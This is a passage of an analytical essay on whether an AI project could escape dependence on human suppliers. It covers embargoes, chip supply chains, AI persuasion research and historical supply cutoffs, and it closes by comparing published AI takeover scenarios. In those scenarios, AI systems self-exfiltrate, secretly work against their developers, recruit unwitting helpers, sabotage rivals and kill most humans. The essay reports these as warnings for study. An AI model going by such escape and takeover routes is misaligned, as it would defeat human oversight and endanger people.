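Kokotajlo didn't think this would change much. He argued that the company could buy ASML, or its AI systems could steal ASML's data. It could also offer ASML's suppliers enormous sums to supply it instead, and build its own machines in less than six months. ASML's managers are fallible, so the AI systems might persuade or trick them. He added that ASML is about the strongest monopoly anyone could name, and that robots and raw materials have many more sellers, who would find it hard to act together against a rich buyer.

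Davidson agreed that ASML was one of the hardest cases, but suspected that many parts of the chip supply chain have monopolies as strong as TSMC's. He doubted that theft would work, because these companies already keep important data offline and much of the rest is in people's heads. Going to ASML's suppliers would take many months, because ASML built its factories from many years of their output.

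For example, suppose ASML's plants contain ten years of its suppliers' production, and the AI systems design a process that needs only a tenth as much. The company would still have to wait a year for the parts, even if the suppliers sold to nobody else. To finish in six months, it would need a process that used a twentieth as much, or suppliers that could expand quickly.

Much of the exchange concerns price. If ASML's machines are worth $100 billion to the leading company and a rival would pay $60 billion for them in six months, ASML has little reason to accept less than $60 billion now. Davidson thought Kokotajlo's strongest argument was that the leader might prevent anyone else from developing comparable AI for years, perhaps by sabotage. ASML would then have no rival buyer to wait for and might accept much less. Price matters to Davidson and Kokotajlo because a company that gives away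 most of its gains is less likely to outgrow the rest of the world, which Davidson considers harder for one company than for a country. Price matters less for securing supplies, because the machines can make the same number of chips whatever the company pays for them.

Under an embargo, ASML would refuse to sell the AI company EUV machines at any price. Davidson's estimate of the resulting delay is more convincing than Kokotajlo's, especially since Carl Zeiss SMT, the only supplier of the mirrors in those machines, could refuse as well. But the delay might not hurt the AI company much if TSMC kept selling it chips made on existing machines, because it might finish its own machines before it ran short of chips. Outsiders trying to stop the project would therefore need TSMC to refuse too.

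### Trading towards independence

Kokotajlo also described how a company might use trade to become self-sufficient. It would sell lucrative products, such as drugs, films, games and software, and spend the money on raw materials and physical labour to build a robot industry that could soon expand by itself. Once that industry was large enough, the company would no longer need customers or suppliers and would have almost no use for its cash.

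An embargo could break this route at any of the first three steps.

| Step | What outsiders would have to stop | Who would have to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | Payments from customers | Nearly every large market |
| Buying materials and labour | One input the company can't replace | Every seller of that input |
| Building its own industry | Work at the sites | The governments that control the sites |
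| Growing without trade | Nothing is left to withhold | – |

Stopping the company's sales is probably the least effective choice. If the company earned $300 billion a year and lost two-thirds of its markets, it would still have $100 billion to spend, about six times the cost of the first phase of Musk's chip factory. Customers would also have to give up products they wanted. Stopping its purchases takes fewer participants, because the loss of a single essential input can halt construction. The company can protect itself against frozen bank accounts by buying goods such as copper early and storing them in its own warehouse.

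The third step depends on where the company builds. Davidson expects factories in many countries to make the new machines, which would let host governments tax the factories. Those governments could also close them. Kokotajlo replied that European colonisers built mines, plantations and railways on other people's land, often through trade that looked peaceful, and still ended up with most of the gains. The comparison is a fair warning about unequal bargaining, but European armies and navies often protected those investments. A company without such protection would need the host government's consent until its own industry could defend itself.

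Kokotajlo thinks even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it was months or years ahead in AI, provided that nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. He added that even an embargo might fail, depending on how much industry and raw material a robot economy needs to get started. If it needs chip factories and a dozen kinds of mine, outsiders would have years to act. But he also put the chance at between 5% and 50% that superintelligent systems could go from software to tiny self-copying machines in less than three months, after buying access to many existing laboratories. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5%. If that happened, an embargo that took governments three months to negotiate would come too late.

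### How many people have to agree

Automation would reduce the number of people a project has to win over. Suppose one adult in 10,000, or more than 500,000 people worldwide, would willingly help a project that most governments opposed. That would be far too few if the project needed tens of millions of workers, as Cotra and Lee believe AI systems do today. If it needed only 1,000, there would be hundreds of willing people for each job, which supports Cotra's concern about willing defectors. Coercing 1,000 people would also be far easier than coercing millions.

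The calculation changes if the helpers need rare skills. If only 30,000 people in the world can maintain a certain kind of machine, one in 10,000 of them is three people. Lee also doubts that AI systems would depend on a small group of people for long. He argues that if a thousand human bodies were enough, robots that broke down every week could do the work, because the AI systems could keep repairing or replacing them.

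An AI project that trades openly and legally may need the goodwill of far fewer people than the number whose work supplies it. A copper miner in Chile doesn't choose the mine's customers and may never learn who they are. A few managers make that choice, and officials could overrule them. If governments ban the trade, every clerk and driver who handles a delivery could report it.

### How persuasive AI is

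Recent experiments give some idea of whether AI systems could change these people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the first three of its four studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, and the best could win £1,000.

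| Persuader | Average shift, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 to 14 points |

The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can deliver. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

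In the fourth study, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with the neutral chat, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. Personal information may make AI more persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites an experiment with 900 people in which GPT-4, given some information about the person, had 81% higher odds of persuading them than a human without that information.

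The effects of AI persuasion fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations disappeared in less than five months. An AI project needs its suppliers to keep selling for years. It could talk to the same people repeatedly, but they would also hear from its opponents, who may have persuasive AI of their own.

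The participants were also paid volunteers with almost nothing at stake, whereas an executive asked to defy an embargo could go to prison and has lawyers and colleagues to consult. So although the experiments make it plausible that AI could help a project win public sympathy or delay a government's decision, they are weak evidence that it could persuade a supplier to break the law.

### Money in American elections

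AI companies' investors and executives have spent heavily on politics, mostly through super PACs, American committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

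AI political spending produced poor results in November. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats. They backed the losing candidate in South Carolina with $4.8 million, and her opponent called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. OpenAI's Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

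An article on the office website of Democratic congressman Ted Lieu gives a more favourable figure, reporting that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed by then won their primaries. But a committee can achieve a high success rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows this with the cryptocurrency industry's network, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October.

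Money can also influence politicians by making them afraid of becoming the next target, an effect that election results don't measure. So far it has not achieved the industry's main goal of limiting state AI laws. According to NOTUS, a push to do so failed twice in Congress in 2025 because members of both parties opposed it.

Still, keeping supplies is easier than getting a new law passed, because the project only has to prevent governments from agreeing on a cutoff. Governments may also be reluctant to harm a company whose products they use. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed AI contracts with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). Foreign governments have less reason to hesitate, and China's magnet controls affected Tesla in 2025 despite Musk's wealth.

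### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic was missing from the Pentagon's list because of a dispute that nearly tested a supply cutoff. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

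When negotiations failed in February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, CBS News reported. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out that the ban could be disastrous, because Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia had invested billions in Anthropic and also supplied the military. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon and Nvidia, so it would have lost much of its computing power if both had obeyed.

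They did not have to choose. Anthropic replied that Hegseth had no legal authority for such a ban, and the Pentagon's formal letter in March was much narrower. According to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, the letter designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and restricted the use of Claude only in work done directly for the Pentagon. Microsoft's lawyers reached a similar conclusion. Microsoft, Google and Amazon kept offering Claude to their other customers, according to a CNN report carried by KQ2. In April, Anthropic signed its chip deal with Google and Broadcom.

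Anthropic could not use its influence to prevent the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation or quickly overturn it. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one version of the designation unlawful, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld another by two votes to one (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, since it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

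The Pentagon's dependence on Claude also weakened its position. Trump gave it and some other agencies up to six months to replace the models, and Amodei offered to keep supplying them at nominal cost during the change. American forces were in combat at the time. A government that relies on an AI project can't easily cut ties immediately, and six months is a long time for a project whose software is improving quickly.

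Anthropic kept its supplies mainly because the statute was narrow and several large companies had their own reasons to keep doing business with it. Those companies sell to Anthropic, invest in it and resell its models, so a complete break would have cost them money. An assessor should count such interests as real protection against a hostile official acting alone, but as much weaker protection against a law that banned chip sales to a project by name. Under such a law, the lawyers who told Microsoft it could continue doing business with Anthropic would have to tell it to stop.

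## What happened when states were cut off from essential supplies

Anthropic kept its supplies, so its dispute with the Pentagon can't show how a project would manage without them. States have had to manage without essential supplies many times, and the table compares five cases.

| | German nitrates, 1914 | German fuel, 1939 | American rubber, 1942 | Russian electronics, 2022 | Chinese chips, 2019–2026 |
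|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply lost | About half of all nitrogen | More than half of all oil | About 90% | Nearly all direct Western sales | TSMC's fabs, EUV machines, the best AI chips and memory |
| Stockpile | Months | About 4 months | About a year | Unknown | Large, but nearly used up |
| Know-how beforehand | A working ammonia plant | A commercial plant since 1927 | A German recipe and small American plants | Fabs several generations old | Fabs with ASML machines and trained staff |
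| Time to substitute | 8 months for explosives | 8 years from the 1936 plan to the peak | About 2 years | Months, through traders | 3 years for phone chips; AI chips still far behind |
| Extra cost | State loans for new plants | Several times the price of imported petrol | About $700 million for plants | Much higher prices | Slow production and many rejects |
| Still missing | Fertiliser | Enough fuel, once bombing began | Natural rubber for heavy tyres | Advanced processors, airliner parts | EUV machines, enough good memory |
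| Outcome | Germany fought on, but civilians starved | Success until May 1944 | Success | Weapons production continued | Success in phones; under 4% of Nvidia's AI computing output |

### Nitrates and rubber

Germany needed nitrogen compounds for explosives and fertiliser, and before the First World War it bought about half of them from Chile as saltpetre. A British blockade stopped the shipments in 1914. The German army had planned for a short war, and its stocks would have run out during 1915.

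Eleven months before the war, the chemical company BASF had opened the first Haber-Bosch plant, at Oppau, to make ammonia from hydrogen and nitrogen in the air. Chemists knew how to turn ammonia into the nitric acid needed for explosives, but BASF had never done so on a large scale. In September 1914 its engineer Carl Bosch promised the government that the company would do it, and by May 1915 Oppau was producing large quantities of nitrates. A much larger plant at Leuna made its first ammonia in April 1917, less than a year after construction began.

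The army took most of this nitrogen, and farmers got far less than before the war. Harvests shrank, partly because of the nitrogen shortage and partly because the army had also taken men and horses. Hundreds of thousands of civilians died of hunger and the diseases that came with it. BASF had replaced the missing explosives, but the country was still short of nitrogen.

The United States lost about 90% of its natural rubber supply when Japan conquered South-East Asia in early 1942. American stockpiles held roughly a year's consumption. German chemists had invented a good synthetic rubber in 1929, and American companies had the recipe and some experience with similar materials. The government paid for about fifty plants and made rival companies share their patents and research. Output of synthetic rubber rose from about 22,000 tons in 1942 to more than 700,000 in 1944, roughly as much rubber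 as the country used in a year before the war.

Meanwhile Americans made their tyres last longer. The government set a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour and rationed petrol, even in regions that had plenty of it, so that people would drive less. The heaviest tyres still needed some natural rubber, which came from Ceylon, Liberia and Latin America.

### Fuel, until the bombers came

Germany had little oil but plenty of coal. In 1938 it got more than 60% of its oil from overseas, a supply that a blockade could stop. The chemical company IG Farben had been making petrol from coal at Leuna since 1927, and the Nazi government began a huge expansion of this production in 1936. By 1943 synthetic plants supplied about half of Germany's oil and nearly all of its aviation fuel. Much of the remaining oil came from Romania.

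American bombers began a sustained attack on the plants in May 1944. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, which studied the results at the end of the war, found that the plants' output fell from 316,000 tons a month when the attacks began to 17,000 in September. Output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000. Germany assigned hundreds of thousands of people to repairs, but the bombers kept coming back. The programme had passed the growth threshold for fuel but failed at the defence threshold.

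The raids also reduced supplies of explosives and synthetic rubber, because the chemical complexes that made fuel also made ingredients for both. Leuna, which had helped save Germany's explosives supply in the First World War, produced both nitrogen and fuel in the Second. An AI project that puts its chip factory, power plant and data centre on one site runs a similar risk of losing several of them at once.

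### Olson's argument that no good is essential

Blockades and bombing often achieve less than the people who order them expect, and the economist Mancur Olson tried to explain why in *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963). He asked how Britain, which depended heavily on foreign food, had survived the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars without famine. Olson argued that only some uses of any good are essential. A rich country uses food to make cakes and fatten cattle as well as to keep people alive, so when imports fall, it can give up the luxuries and still feed its people.

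Second World War figures from the economics website VoxEU fit this account. Before the war, Britain imported nearly two-thirds of its calories. By 1942 food imports had fallen to half their rate in the first months of the war, but people were eating about as many calories as before. During the war, the government rationed the more luxurious foods but never bread or potatoes.

Olson had made the same argument about German ball bearings a year earlier. In 1943 American bombers largely destroyed the factories around Schweinfurt, which held about half of Germany's capacity, with almost no visible effect on arms production. Many German machines had ball bearings they didn't need, so engineers gave them plain ones. Managers also rebuilt the lost capacity at scattered sites. Olson criticised planners who chose targets with Leontief's input-output method, because it assumes that each industry needs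 its inputs in fixed proportions. (Binder's growth calculations make the same assumption.)

Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, wrote after the war that arms production would have stopped within four months if the Allies had kept attacking bearing factories after the Schweinfurt raids. If he was right, the raids failed partly because they stopped too soon, which gave Germany the time it needed to find substitutes.

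Olson accepted that substitution has limits. He thought economic warfare failed mainly against rich economies, which can give up many inessential uses, and when it stopped only part of a supply. He gave German fuel in 1944 as his example of a case beyond those limits. Germany was already using synthetic fuel as a substitute, and in August it also lost Romania's oilfields. By December, the army's plan for its Ardennes offensive relied on capturing Allied fuel.

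Olson's argument is encouraging for a state that loses half its advanced chips, because the state can divert chips from phones and games consoles to AI. The argument is much less encouraging for a state that has never had an EUV machine, since that state has none to divert from less important uses.

### What losing Russian gas cost Germany

When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Germany was buying about 55% of its gas from Russia and had no terminal of its own for importing gas by ship. A group of economists predicted that losing Russian gas would reduce national output by 1% to 3% in the first year. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6% to 12%, and the head of the chemical company BASF warned that a cutoff could destroy the entire economy.

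Russia began to cut gas deliveries in June and stopped its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August. In *The Power of Substitution*, Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) found that the German economy grew by nearly 2% in 2022, shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. The three belonged to the group that had made the low forecast, so they were judging their own work. We can't know how fast Germany would have grown with Russian gas, but a loss of 12% is not credible, since the economy would otherwise have had to grow by around 12%.

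People still suffered. Real wages fell more in 2022 than in any year since 1950, and output of chemicals and glass dropped by as much as a fifth. Factories that needed those products could import them, so the damage didn't spread through the rest of industry. Industry as a whole used 26% less gas and households 17% less.

Much of the dispute had been about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily other inputs can replace gas. If it is exactly zero, losing 20% of the gas costs 20% of output. Moll and colleagues show that at an elasticity of only 0.05, the loss falls to 2.7%, because gas makes up about 1% of the economy's costs. Managers may have been right that their own plants couldn't run without gas but still have overestimated the damage to the country's economy.

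This result depends on how much of the supply is lost. With the same elasticity and cost share, the formula gives a loss of 36% if half of the gas disappears and 87% if nine-tenths does. Germany avoided such losses because other countries sold it more gas, some shipped from the United States through Dutch terminals. It lost the supplier of more than half its gas but had to cut its use by only about 20%.

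Moll and colleagues calculate that Germany's gas stores, which were about 65% full at the end of the winter, would still have been about 25% full if Russian deliveries had stopped in March. This is evidence against the argument, made by some sceptics, that Germany escaped only because it kept filling its stores with Russian gas until August. An AI project can't assume it would do as well if it lost access to a product that only one company makes, such as an EUV machine.

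### Russia's detour through other countries

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan restricted sales of chips and many other goods to Russia. Russian fabs were several generations behind and could not make substitutes for the more advanced chips. Russia's electronics imports fell sharply that spring but recovered within months, as traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and elsewhere resold it goods that Western companies would not deliver.

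Economists at the Kyiv School of Economics estimated that in 2023 Russia spent only about a tenth less on imported goods for its weapons industry than before the sanctions. But it got less for its money. A Bank of Finland study found that between 2021 and 2024 Chinese exporters raised the prices of restricted goods by 87% for Russian buyers and by 9% for others.

Russia kept producing missiles under Western sanctions, and Ukrainian investigators keep finding Western chips in the wreckage. Civilian industries did worse. Car production fell by about two-thirds in 2022, some new Ladas had no airbags, and airlines took spare parts from grounded aircraft. But the economy shrank by less than 2% that year, compared with the 8.5% the International Monetary Fund had forecast. As in Germany, forecasters had underestimated how well a large economy can adapt.

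### China's chips under American controls

China is the closest of the five cases to an AI project because it has lost some of the inputs such a project would need. The United States put Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, on a trade blacklist in 2019, and by late 2020 Huawei could no longer have its chips made at TSMC. The United States added controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools in 2022 and on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

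Huawei had to use Qualcomm processors in its best phones, and the controls limited it to versions without 5G. In late 2023 it returned to its own Kirin processors, now made by SMIC. By October 2026 it had shipped more than 100 million products with these chips, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. If the cutoff was meant to keep Huawei from making advanced phones, it worked for about three years.

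SMIC prints its finest patterns with ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. These can't draw such small features in one exposure, so SMIC exposes the same layer several times. For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone processor made with N+3, SMIC's best process, and found that N+3 packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6, which is several generations old. Epoch AI puts that density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the process behind Nvidia's newest chips.

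The difference in energy use is larger. Huawei's fastest processor core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more work on one watt, making it more than five times as efficient. Ahmad and Wagner attribute part of this gap to Huawei's designs, not SMIC's process. The cutoff is also incomplete, since one version of the phone contains recent memory from Samsung.

SMIC gets substantially fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does with similar processes. It is also slower. Tom's Hardware cites JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished AI processor, compared with about three months at TSMC. Memory is even harder to make. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that only 20% to 30% of the high-bandwidth memory chips from the Chinese company CXMT work, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. At 25%,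 CXMT has to make 2.8 times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same number that work.

**Output.** Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will produce the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's output depends on what memory it can find:

| Huawei AI chips in 2026 | Source of their memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
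| 430,000 | Samsung memory stockpiled in 2024, and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| 80,000 | Other smuggled memory |

About a third of the chips therefore need foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. The processors are less of a problem. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, three times what it thought Huawei would need to produce AI processors by the million.

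Chinese memory production is growing fast, but so is the performance of Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's usable memory will fall from 73 times Huawei's domestic supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But by then Nvidia would also get nine times as much computing as Huawei from each gigabyte, leaving Huawei with about 1% of Nvidia's computing output if it used only Chinese memory of this kind. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also expected Huawei to fall further behind, from 5% of Nvidia's computing output in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even on generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei could make.

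Chinese fabs bought 35% of their equipment from Chinese makers in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). Chinese makers supplied only 18% of the lithography equipment, mostly for less demanding work.

Reuters reported in July that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun producing immersion DUV machines, the type SMIC uses for its best chips (Potkin, 2026). The company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML supplies about 130 in a typical year. Aishengna's machines need further testing, and many of their critical components come from Japanese suppliers. Tom's Hardware attributes the low output for 2026 to delays at those suppliers.

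A month earlier, the AI Futures Project had forecast that China would reach commercial scale with such machines in the mid-2030s. ChinaTechNews presented the July news as an embarrassment for that forecast in *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). That judgment is premature, since five machines for testing are not commercial scale. But if fabs are using 20 of the machines to make chips in volume by the end of 2027, the forecast will look too slow.

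EUV is further away. Chinese researchers completed a prototype in early 2025 that generates EUV light, but by August 2026 it had not exposed a wafer. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. One Chinese team has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, while ASML's production machines deliver roughly 600. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) describes another light source that is three to five years from mass production.

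The developer of that light source says 90% of it is Chinese. SMEE, another Chinese company, says 90% of the key components in its chipmaking lithography systems are Chinese too, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Such figures can be misleading, as the closure figures for the lunar factory were. Even a fully Chinese version of this light source would be too weak for a commercial fab.

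SMIC depends on the ASML machines it already has. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would ban servicing these machines as well as selling new ones. Chinese fabs are preparing by hiring independent engineers and buying parts on the grey market. If the bill passed and US allies followed, American controls would threaten China's existing chip output as well as its growth.

The controls have also given Chinese suppliers a protected market. SMIC earned 90.8% of its record revenue in the third quarter of 2026 from China, according to an article in the state newspaper Global Times (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Since the end of 2025, China has also required fabs that add capacity to buy at least half of the equipment from domestic makers. Lifting the controls would therefore probably not restore China's earlier dependence on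 foreign suppliers.

### Why some substitutes arrived in time

BASF, IG Farben and the American rubber companies all expanded processes that already worked. SMIC did much the same when it made 7-nanometre chips on machines it owned. China has no such starting point for EUV. It knows the principles and has a prototype, but it has never run a production machine.

The substitutes also differed in quality. Nitrate from Oppau was chemically as good as nitrate from Chile, so an army only needed enough of it. A Huawei chip is worse than an Nvidia chip, and Nvidia's chips improve every year. The level China must reach therefore keeps rising if it wants equal computing power, but not if it only wants to run a certain model or make a good phone.

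Trade through other countries helped Russia and Germany more than new production did. Gas from one seller is as good as gas from another, and small chips are easy to hide. If a missile needs 100 foreign chips, a few crates hold enough for a thousand missiles. A data centre with 100,000 AI processors needs more than a thousand tonnes of servers, and such a shipment, worth billions of dollars, is much harder to move unnoticed. Smuggling can still supply the rarest components, as it did with Huawei's high-bandwidth memory. But Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

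Warning time helped countries and companies that used it to prepare. Germany began to expand its fuel plants three years before the war, and Huawei spent 2024 and 2025 collecting foreign processors and memory. Governments that tighten controls step by step give the target a chance to stock up before each step. A sudden and complete cutoff would be more effective but harder for governments to agree on.

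Protection from attack was the greatest difference between the German and American programmes of the Second World War. Both used known chemistry to produce on an enormous scale, but only Germany's plants were within range of enemy bombers. China's fabs have so far faced only trade restrictions, so their progress is not evidence about the defence threshold.

### What carries over to an AI project

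China's experience is direct evidence about what a state programme in a large country could do. Such a programme could probably keep working through an embargo and make worse versions of many missing inputs within a few years. It would have much more trouble growing as fast as a rival with access to suppliers worldwide.

A company is in a weaker position because it cannot do most of what these governments did. The American government could ration petrol, set a speed limit and make rivals share patents. Its rubber plants cost less than half a per cent of one year's national output, but a company has to pay for a new industry from its own funds and persuade others to cooperate. A company also has fewer inessential uses of a scarce supply to give up. An AI developer can move chips from customers to research, as Germany moved nitrogen from farms to explosives, but it cannot take chips from phone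 makers without paying for them.

Germany needed new explosives and fuel every month, but an AI project has the advantage that its installed chips keep working. The wartime cases therefore make a project that controls its own chips and power look more vulnerable in the short run than it is.

None of these states had capable AI, which might considerably shorten the search for a substitute. It would shorten construction less, unless the project already had many capable robots. BASF had been running the Haber-Bosch process for more than two and a half years when it began building the Leuna plant, which still took eleven months. Suppose a replacement for a foreign machine needs four years of research and three years of construction. If AI made the research ten times as fast, the total would fall from seven years to 3.4, and if it made the research a hundred times as fast, the total would still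 be just over three years.

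## The order of events in published AI takeover scenarios

Several writers have imagined, step by step, how AI systems might behave while they still needed human suppliers, which the history of embargoes can't show. Three of the four scenarios below are warnings, and the fourth is a recommendation. The writers chose the dates and outcomes, so the scenarios are not evidence of how likely a takeover is. But in each one the AI has to get from software to physical independence, and we can compare the steps it takes with what is known about robots, magnets and chips.

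### *AI 2027*: people build the robot economy

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In January 2027, the company's safety team finds that its newest model, Agent-2, might be able to escape, break into other companies' servers and keep copying itself there. Agent-2 would still be far from the survival threshold, because people would be running those servers.

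In October a leaked memo warns that a later model, Agent-4, may be working against the company. A committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose purpose is to make the world safe for Agent-4. The scenario also has a second ending, which branches off at the committee's vote and leaves humans in control.

| Date | Software and politics | Chips, power and labour |
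|---|---|---|
| March to December 2027 | AI overtakes the best human coders, then the best AI researchers, then the best experts in every field | OpenBrain has about a fifth of the world's AI computing; TSMC makes most American AI chips |
| Early to mid-2028 | Agent-5 controls OpenBrain's computing, and the US military starts to adopt it | Workers who have lost their jobs to AI build factories under its instructions |
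| End of 2028 | Officials almost always follow its advice | The new factories make a million robots a month |
| 2029 | American and Chinese AIs agree on a joint successor | Robot factories spread around the world; a few human industries still sell to them |
| Mid-2030 | The successor kills nearly all humans | Robots do all the work |

The factories are in special economic zones, where governments waive most regulations. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars, and high salaries attract workers. The first labour is human, directed by Agent-5 through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. The workers convert existing factories to make robots, which help to build better factories. People supply the robot economy with raw materials and energy until it is as large as the human economy, after which it has to find its own.

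In *AI 2027*, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future. Agent-5, which has no robot industry yet, considers a coup that month but decides against it because people could probably still "pull the plug". Cutting off power or labour would have worked throughout 2028, and probably for much of 2029. But a cutoff becomes impossible in practice much earlier, because the people who would have to order it trust Agent-5 and depend on it. Agent-5 therefore crosses the influence threshold at least a year before it could survive without human workers.

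This doesn't require superhuman persuasion. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That seems right, since Agent-5 also brings economic growth, new medicines and weapons, which give the officials strong reasons to keep it running even if it never changes their minds.

### Clymer's hidden bases

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (Clymer, 2025) describes a faster scenario that begins in early 2025. An AI called U3 automates research at the company that created it, secretly gains control of the company's infrastructure and spreads to rival countries and independent networks. It provokes a war between major powers, and later a mass killing brings down most of human society. U3 then uses industrial bases it has prepared in secret and human helpers it has recruited to outpace what remains of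 the world's governments.

Two years is too short for robots to replace the world's workforce. Even if their number doubled every year, it would only quadruple in that time. U3 must therefore depend heavily on its human helpers and on whatever it has stored at the bases. The collapse of the world economy helps U3, because it now has to compete only with the survivors.

U3 also loses its suppliers, so it would have to start making chips or salvage enough of them before its own wore out. Heninger and Byrnes disagree about this problem. Outsiders have their last good opportunity to stop U3 before it spreads beyond its developer. After that, they would have to find copies in several countries and bases they didn't know existed.

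### Sable and the molecular machines

The story in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has elements of both approaches. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, the company Galvanic tests an AI named Sable on 200,000 graphics processors for 16 hours and releases it to corporate customers days later. Sable steals a copy of itself and obtains 2,000 processors, a hundredth of the number used in the test. These are enough to run one unmonitored copy that coordinates all the others.

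Over the next five months, Sable earns and steals money, recruits people who don't know what they are working for, and sabotages rival AI developers. It promotes robotics research and has a human intermediary set up advanced robots in a remote barn. But it still needs people to run the power plants and data centres, and it can't reach some military AI laboratories that might build a competitor. It therefore looks for a way to weaken human control without losing the infrastructure.

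Sable causes a disaster that kills a tenth of the world's population within six months. The survivors need AI to help them cope, so they devote every graphics processor in the world to a version called Sable-mini. The shortage of workers also ends all resistance to automation. About a year later, factories start making humanoid robots to replace the dead. The intervals add up to nearly two years from Sable's release to the start of robot production.

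Three years after leaving Galvanic's laboratory, Sable works out how to redesign itself and quickly becomes superintelligent. In about a week it develops tiny factories that assemble molecules, which lead to machines that may double in number every hour. At that rate, one gram of machines would become a million tonnes in 40 hours, given enough energy and raw material. Sable then no longer needs humanoid robots, conventional power plants or people.

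A cutoff would have been most likely to work in the five months before the disaster, when the world could still have done without Sable. But outsiders would have needed to know that the copies on many companies' networks were working together. After the disaster, people who shut down the processors would also have lost Sable's help, which was keeping some of them alive.

### Plan A: governments keep control of the chips

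*AI 2040: Plan A*, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes what the group thinks governments should do, unlike its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. In the new scenario, the United States and China intervene to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

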